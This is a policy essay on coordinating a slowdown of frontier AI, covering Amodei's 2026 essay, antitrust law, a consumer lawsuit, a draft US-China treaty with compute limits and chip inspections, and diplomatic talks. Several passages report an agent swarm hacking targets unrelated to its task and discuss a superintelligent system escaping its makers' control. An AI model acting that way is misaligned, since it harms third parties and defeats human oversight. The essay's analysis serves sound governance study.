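That is a promise to pause, and companies from both the United States and China made it. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. When one of its models fails, it has no duty to warn its competitors, and they have no duty to stop. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. The changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 show how little the other signatories can do when a company rewrites its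 own rules.

### The events of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Two things had persuaded him that companies had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

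Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed unconditionally only to the first step, and he called parts of the agreement among companies legally challenging without government support.

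The heads of three rival labs replied to the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. About an hour after it appeared, Musk wrote "Dario is right", which surprised people because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz also pointed out that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

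These replies committed the companies to very different things. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety rules, but said OpenAI could start work without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition law. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction but promised no action. Nobody gave a speed, a date or a test result that would make a company stop.

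This was a modest start compared with what the state legislators had asked for nine days earlier. They wanted the labs to negotiate terms together that outsiders could verify. As far as the public knew, the labs had not negotiated any terms. Two of them had offered to give outsiders access, which would help with verifying any future terms.

The heads of four leading labs endorsed a slowdown in a single Saturday, which shows how fast companies can move. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. David Sacks, a former Trump official who argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

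By early December they had partly met the challenge. Anthropic's evaluators had started work, and both companies had delayed some training. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced at the end of September, had encouraged similar access for evaluators across the industry. But the four companies had apparently published no joint agreement on pace, and each company had decided on its delays independently. None of the four leaders seems to have publicly withdrawn his support, though Musk and Hassabis had promised very little.

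Amodei's emphasis had moved towards legislation. In his second essay, on 30 November, he outlined a law built on five principles, including embedded evaluators and speed limits, and presented Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary, unilateral first moves towards following it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported him warning that the big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Congress had largely stalled on AI, but the Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. The argument for preferring an agreement among companies because Washington was too slow may therefore have been a little weaker in December than in September.

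### Why competition law stands in the way

When Amodei wrote that companies would need the government's help, he had antitrust (competition) law in mind. In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking this law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

Courts applying that ban judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them. Price fixing is the classic example. An agreement to limit output is another, and a pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

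Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, takes the rule on output from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that price fixing and limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

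The Court's handling of that case gives companies slightly more hope than the rule does. The Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA, because teams in a league have to agree on some things to have any games to sell. It weighed the television plan under the rule of reason, and the NCAA still lost. AI companies could argue that their product also needs some cooperation to be used safely. But unlike a college football team, an AI company can make and sell its product without its rivals' cooperation.

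Even if a court weighed a pause under the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Companies that defended a pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

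Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from the engineers' case. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies, and a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that follows a failed test than on the engineers' ban, which covered every project, dangerous or not. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider that it could face years of litigation before any court accepts the distinction.

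The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that the companies agreed. There may be no agreement if each company stops for its own reasons, but a signed document that defines the trigger, requires notices, lets inspectors check compliance and punishes defectors would be evidence of one. Stopping independently is therefore the safest option legally, but it gives each company the least reason to believe its rivals will stop.

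Hiring a shared auditor reduces this problem but does not remove it. Each company signs a contract only with the auditor, but if one company's failed test stops another from releasing a product, the contracts together still restrict output. OpenAI's assist clause has the same problem, because a rival that accepted OpenAI's help would be agreeing that OpenAI, its competitor, should leave the market. Felstead thinks this might violate Section 1, depending on the terms.

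This may help explain what the companies did after September. A company can give evaluators access or delay its own model on its own.

### The consumers' lawsuit

The legal risk led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they hope to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They also argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

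The plaintiffs object to the companies settling AI safety among themselves, but not to their asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. Nor do the plaintiffs deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if safety were left to private, self-serving agreements among powerful companies.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the replies amounted to an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one because he did not say what SpaceXAI would do, and Hassabis left the details open. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, and much of Amodei's essay asked for government action. Altman's remark that OpenAI could begin without an exemption may help the plaintiffs more, though he was describing work to build confidence in OpenAI's safety, which a company can do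 by itself. The companies' best defence may be that they never made an agreement, which is awkward for supporters of an agreement among the companies.

The September reports describe only the complaint, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case owes three times the damage it caused. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $5 a month for a year, the damage would be $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the pause.

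### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects certain conduct from legal action if it meets set conditions. Amodei asked for something like this on 12 September when he called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought it would help if the government mediated such talks, or at least allowed them.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing US competition law, published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and later became the FTC's chair. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked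 them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

The agencies could issue new guidelines on when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it gives its view of a particular plan in advance. Either would be quicker than passing a law. But neither would stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing, so the lawsuit of 18 September could have gone ahead anyway. An informal waiver from the White House would not stop such suits either.

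Stronger protection would have to come from Congress, and Felstead suggests two existing laws it could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, the companies would owe $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Congress could amend it to cover restrictions that are clearly linked to reducing a specific risk, limited in time, and open to review.

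The other model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. In the third step of coordinated pausing, an AI version of this law could protect a company that warns its rivals about a failed test, but it would not protect the rivals if they then agreed to stop work.

Congress could pass a law that makes companies stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Competition law would then hardly matter, since Congress would be requiring the companies to stop. Felstead calls this the cleanest answer and also the least likely in the near term. It would also replace the companies' agreement with regulation.

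Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The accusation is hard to assess because nobody has drafted the exemption. Companies would find it difficult to use permission to exchange test results and warnings to collude on prices. General permission to decide together how quickly products improve would be far more valuable to the largest AI companies, and Felstead also opposes granting it.

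### Who gains from a pause

Any agreement to produce less invites the suspicion that the producers will benefit. During a pause, AI companies could keep selling their existing models, spend less on new ones, and not worry about a rival releasing a better product. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had already argued that the fears in an essay Amodei published in June conveniently crushed his competitors.

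In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a more careful version. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says each proposal would help Anthropic, which he believed was winning the race at the time. Anthropic wanted the government to require testing and auditing practices that it had already adopted, so its rivals would have to make most of the changes.

According to a reply from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's safety law, for example, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The reply adds that Anthropic prefers pacing that would restrain the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up.

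Whether a pause protects the leader's monopoly depends on its terms. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a challenger, and both stop for six months. The leader is still six months ahead, and has earned half a year's revenue without anyone threatening its position. If the pause only limits work beyond the leader's current level, the challenger can use those six months to catch up, and the leader would lose its whole lead. But it still matters who sets the limit and how often they raise it, and a company that expects to be just below the limit has its own reasons to support a low one.

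A company founded after the pact is a harder case. If it doesn't sign, it can overtake the members while they wait. The members could invite it to join, but it has little reason to accept. They could also ask the government to bind it to the pact, but that would mean seeking legal restrictions on a new competitor. The members would have reason to do this whether they had formed an honest safety pact or a cartel, so no one could tell which it was from the request alone.

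Independent evaluators could help by confirming that a dangerous test result was real and that the members had not invented it to keep prices up. Karpf doubts they would stay independent for long. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at AI companies. If they earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned, he expects many would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

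The small professional world that makes agreement easier also makes it harder to keep evaluators independent, since they may be former colleagues of the companies' employees. The companies could reduce this problem by paying evaluators through a common fund that none of them controls and barring evaluators from taking jobs with them for a few years, but someone would have to enforce those rules.

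The largest group outside the pact would be the Chinese companies. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of heart in China, and Amodei's plan covers only companies in democracies. Amodei accepted that this limits how far they can slow down. If they slowed by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would "pull ahead". With a lead of seven to nine months, the American companies could all keep the agreement and still use up their lead before gaining the extra year he hoped for, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

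## The case for a treaty between a few states

A treaty between the United States and China would make Chinese developers slow down too, so American companies would not use up their lead. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem.

### What two governments can do

The US and Chinese governments together have legal power over nearly every frontier AI company. Either government can order its companies to stop, send inspectors to check, and fine or close any that refuse. The order would also bind companies founded later.

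Governments also control borders, so customs officers can track and stop shipments of the specialised chips that frontier AI depends on. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's supply. Intelligence services can look for data centres using satellites or electricity use, and recruit sources inside a rival's project. Companies have no lawful way to do most of this to a competitor.

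The most detailed plan for using these powers is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They expect large data centres to be fairly easy to check, because intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are.

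Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others didn't, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So they want the two governments to lead the treaty and then bring in nearly every other country. The two governments would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join, and sanction those that still refuse.

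### Why rivals might agree

The two governments have the power to stop the race, but they may not want to. In 2024 the USCC, the congressional commission on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind such a programme are reasons to avoid a race.

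They accept two of those beliefs for the sake of argument. One is that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The first belief would be true only if superintelligence improved a country's forces too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also defeated nuclear deterrence.

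Suppose both are true, and the United States starts to race. If Chinese leaders think an American project will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeds. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the conflict stays limited. Katzke and Futerman think this danger can be avoided only if Beijing fails to grasp what superintelligence means, the United States hides an enormous project, or Beijing believes it can still win the race itself.

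The United States could also lose control of what it builds. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy its makers if it stopped obeying them. The system is worth racing for because its abilities would jump suddenly, but such a jump also leaves the least time to test it.

Even a government that avoided war and kept control of its AI system would face a third danger, at home. Whoever commanded the system might have more power than any court or legislature could check, so the United States could lose its own democracy by winning a race it had entered to protect democracy.

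These dangers can change which game the two states are playing. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both slow down. Suppose 4 is the value of winning safely, failure is worth 0, and the state has an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers. Its chance of getting past them all is about 51%, so racing alone is worth about 2 on average. The state now prefers to slow down if its rival does too. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma".

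The result depends on the odds. If the state has a 95% chance of avoiding each danger, racing alone is worth about 3.4, and the state still wants to race. But failure could mean a nuclear war or a machine that nobody can stop. If failure counts as −10 instead of 0, racing alone is worth about 2 again, even at 95%.

Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead fits this argument. If Chinese officials believe the same about the United States, they have a strong motive to sabotage American AI before it pulls ahead.

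The argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because they can want their country to lead without expecting a rival to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but in 2026 the two are hard to separate. They expected that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly because the wider economy would not depend on the project. That may be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is much less true of OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn money by selling the same models they are trying to improve.

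### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty, with articles and a commentary on each. They released it in 2025 and published it in the proceedings of a conference in July 2026. They fear that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods, but they argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

Each party would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the parties would presume that anyone who broke the treaty's limits without permission was trying to build one. A government that broke the limits could not excuse itself by claiming a harmless purpose.

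The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, and they could admit others later. Both would have to agree on every new policy. They would also appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the limits, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly. Other countries might join its discussions by invitation, but at first only the United States and China could change the rules those countries had to follow.

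The main rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and waits for American and Chinese inspectors to agree |
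| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden, with the same possible exceptions |

The upper limit on training computation is low. DeepSeek used about four times that much to train R1, which it released in January 2025, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose to limit computation, which inspectors can count.

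To count computing power, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would update their lists of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the list until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

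The chip limit reinforces the training limit, because a cheat who stayed below the chip limit could train a forbidden model only very slowly. Running at full speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

This protection would not last if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a cheater would need only 1/81 as much, and 16 chips could do the work in nine days instead of two years. A single discovery, the transformer design behind current language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

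For this reason they would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, and gathering their own intelligence. Relatively few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, which would make this easier.

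If some research continued anyway, the parties would have to keep lowering the limits, perhaps by a factor of three each year, and the council's voting rule could make that difficult. The head of the technical body could lower the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but after that either Washington or Beijing could veto the change, just as either could veto a loosening of the treaty.

At first, inspectors would probably need to be on site to confirm that companies were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking. For a training run between the two limits, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, even if the site was in France or India. The parties could also call for "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. The two governments would keep spying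 on each other as well, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone.

A government that discovered a forbidden training run on its own territory would have to report it and shut it down. If a government was itself behind the run, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes so that the parties seldom have to take such action. Moving chips to a few known places would also help with enforcement by making them easier to watch and disable. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them.

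Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all of this at once. Governments would start with undemanding steps that build confidence and make AI work more transparent, then take on more demanding ones as political support grew. Arms control has often developed this way. Stages make it easier for governments to begin, but they take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes the treaty harder to carry out because there will be more chips to find and perhaps secret government data centres too.

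### What the treaty would cost

The draft acknowledges several drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The risk of leaks is considerable because a developer training a medium-sized model would have to show all its code and data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with both governments.

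A government could also abuse its new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would be worse for freedom. They think that if a private company built it under present conditions and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold that power. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is 50 years away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

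A shorter halt would have smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would lift the restrictions after researchers had succeeded at alignment for years and agreed on which methods work, and after governments had strong controls against misuse. Some AI companies hope to speed this up by having AI do the alignment research, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if they were misaligned.

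The treaty would also leave existing chips in use, so that people could keep the AI they have. This increases the danger of breakout, because a government that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run with chips it already had. If the parties instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and the other governments would have far longer to respond.

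The most serious problem may be that AI has advanced too far for the draft as written. Scher and colleagues wanted development to stop before anyone had trained AI that could do a large part of AI research. After that point, they wrote, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive inspection. They said in 2025 that their plan would be sufficient "if implemented today", but by 2026, as Amodei said, AI was already helping to build its successors. If governments signed the draft as it stands, they would forbid large new models but leave people free to use existing ones that can help with the forbidden research.

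### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 also starts with a deal between the United States and China, but would let frontier development continue. It calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

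| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project's slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | Stops | Continues slowly in several companies and countries |
| Arrival of superintelligence | Once governments think it is safe, perhaps after decades | 2040 |
| What developers reveal | Their chips, and the code and data for medium-sized training runs, to inspectors | Everything except the model weights, so that outside groups can check their work |

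A slowdown appeals to governments because their companies can keep improving their products and people still get some of the benefits. It also prevents any single company or country from ending up with all the power, which is the third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*. The parties could study each new generation of models before building the next, whereas researchers under the draft treaty would have to prepare for superintelligence by working on weaker systems.

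But a slowdown gives negotiators more to argue about. The draft treaty sets a limit, and a training run is either above or below it. To agree on a slowdown, the parties would also have to decide how fast AI development may go, and decide again as methods improve. A country that is behind will want a different pace from one that is ahead.

The plans also treat knowledge in opposite ways. If companies reveal everything except their model weights, outsiders can see whether the companies are cheating, but they can also learn the companies' methods. This would help developers outside the deal catch up, and Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods already cut the computation needed to a third each year. A government might accept this risk if every country with enough chips had joined. If some had not, their developers could use the disclosed methods to keep advancing, which could undermine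 the slowdown that openness was meant to make possible.

Neither group thinks governments are ready to sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not yet exist. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

### What governments have agreed so far

International diplomacy on advanced AI began with three large summits, none of which set a limit on development that governments would enforce. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies. In Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement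 of principles on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The two governments that matter most, the US and China, then began to talk directly. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could stop disputes from getting worse.

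The American and Chinese government texts match closely, except in what they call AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. So does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

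Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and it could be useful in a similar way. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Chinese leaders would be less likely to mistake the attack for an act of war if Washington could quickly tell Beijing it was an accident. But the two governments did not say publicly what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what either side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's agents had attacked an American company that summer, and it is unclear from the public texts whether Washington would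 have had to report a similar incident to Beijing.

Both measures open a channel without limiting development. In the assurance game, they do little to raise *p*, the probability that the other side slows down, because neither side has promised to do so. Trump's officials also wanted to keep the talks from expanding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

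On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York what he expected from the next round of talks, due that month. The two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped they would exchange ideas on keeping human judgment in command of AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that these plans involved no commitment to slow down. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

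Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement in its headline but does not specify what the guardrails are, and Xinhua's article does not mention them.

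It is unclear whether officials held the exchange they had promised for November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But by early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published any testing method or alert threshold from one. Officials may have made progress privately, though the November round produced only general statements in public.

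**The understanding on military AI.** On 20 November, after returning home, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

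These are two different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision, AI could not choose even a minor target by itself. If the rule covers only major actions, its scope depends heavily on what "major" means. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge, so the public account of this understanding comes from the American side. Just over a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

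The 2026 understanding is also less new than it sounds. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other military action is a real step if both sides meant it. But the principle only covers how armed forces use AI, so a government could follow it while its companies built superintelligence as fast as they could. Bessent himself said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

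All of this belongs to the very beginning of the draft treaty's first stage. Scher and colleagues would start by building confidence and transparency, and a working incident channel would help with that. Almost nothing from the later stages exists. Neither government has given the other a list of its chips or let the other's inspectors into a data centre, and they have not agreed on a limit for any training run.

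The United States is using its control over chips to stay ahead of China. It tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could strain the improved relations. Under the draft treaty, the two countries would use such controls together against anyone who refused to join. At present, the US controls mainly give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make Chinese chips harder for outsiders to count.

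Britain wants a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good.

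So far Burnham has proposed principles, but not a limit on training or a pause. Disclosure and independent checks could grow into verification if governments made them compulsory. He would also need the support of a government that, as Stan reported, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

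## The case for each government binding its own companies first

The United States could slow its own AI companies without waiting for the G20 or Beijing. Some people who want a slowdown think it should do that first. They see an agreement among companies and an agreement among states as two stages of one plan. Each government would set common limits for its own companies, then negotiate with other governments, offering limits it knows it can deliver.

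### Why start at home

A common limit would remove much of the companies' fear of one another. OpenAI would not have to guess whether Anthropic would stop, because the same law would require both to stop, and a court could fine either one for carrying on. The companies would also avoid most of the antitrust risk of making a pact among themselves.

A government that bound its own companies first would find it easier to negotiate abroad. By inspecting them, it learns how many chips they have, which tests work and what a slowdown costs, and it can show another government the results. A president can promise a limit in a treaty without a domestic law, but the other side has to wonder whether Congress will pass one and whether the companies will obey.

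The American lead over China gives Washington some time to negotiate. Suppose the lead is eight months. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept going, the lead would last eight months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, they would lose half a month of lead each month, so it would last 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 32 months. Chinese companies might also slow down because they would have less to copy, and then the lead would last longer.

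One objection is that Washington would be giving up its best leverage over Beijing. If American companies have already slowed down, China can benefit without signing anything. Washington could address this by giving its limit an end date and renewing it only if China adopted a similar limit. But companies that expected the limit to end would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to speed up development afterward.

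The plan also depends on a government willing to slow its own companies. In July 2026, many of those companies' employees asked Washington to prepare for it.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

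The signatories asked for preparation, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought this helped the statement attract support, because someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want it to be possible. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, said that a way of pacing AI "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis".

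akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half came from Anthropic. By one rough count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many senior researchers signed, so the list says more about the companies' scientific leadership than about their whole workforce. The software developer Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Musk's company was the conspicuous absence among the leading American developers.

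OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The next day Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported.

The signatories agreed on the request but not on who should act first. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate "voluntarily, even before the [US government] gets involved". He signed partly to create common knowledge, meaning that people share a worry and know that the others share it. In an assurance game, such knowledge raises *p*, each party's estimate of the chance that the other will slow down.

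Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation immediately. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to the two-stage plan. Wolfe would start with more openness at home about how companies train and use their most advanced systems, while building the means for an international agreement that each side could check.

Schulman's and Surraco's preferences are compatible if companies design the limits and the government then makes them compulsory. Companies know more about what would work. But they have an interest in limits they can easily meet, so the government would need enough expertise of its own to spot a weak design.

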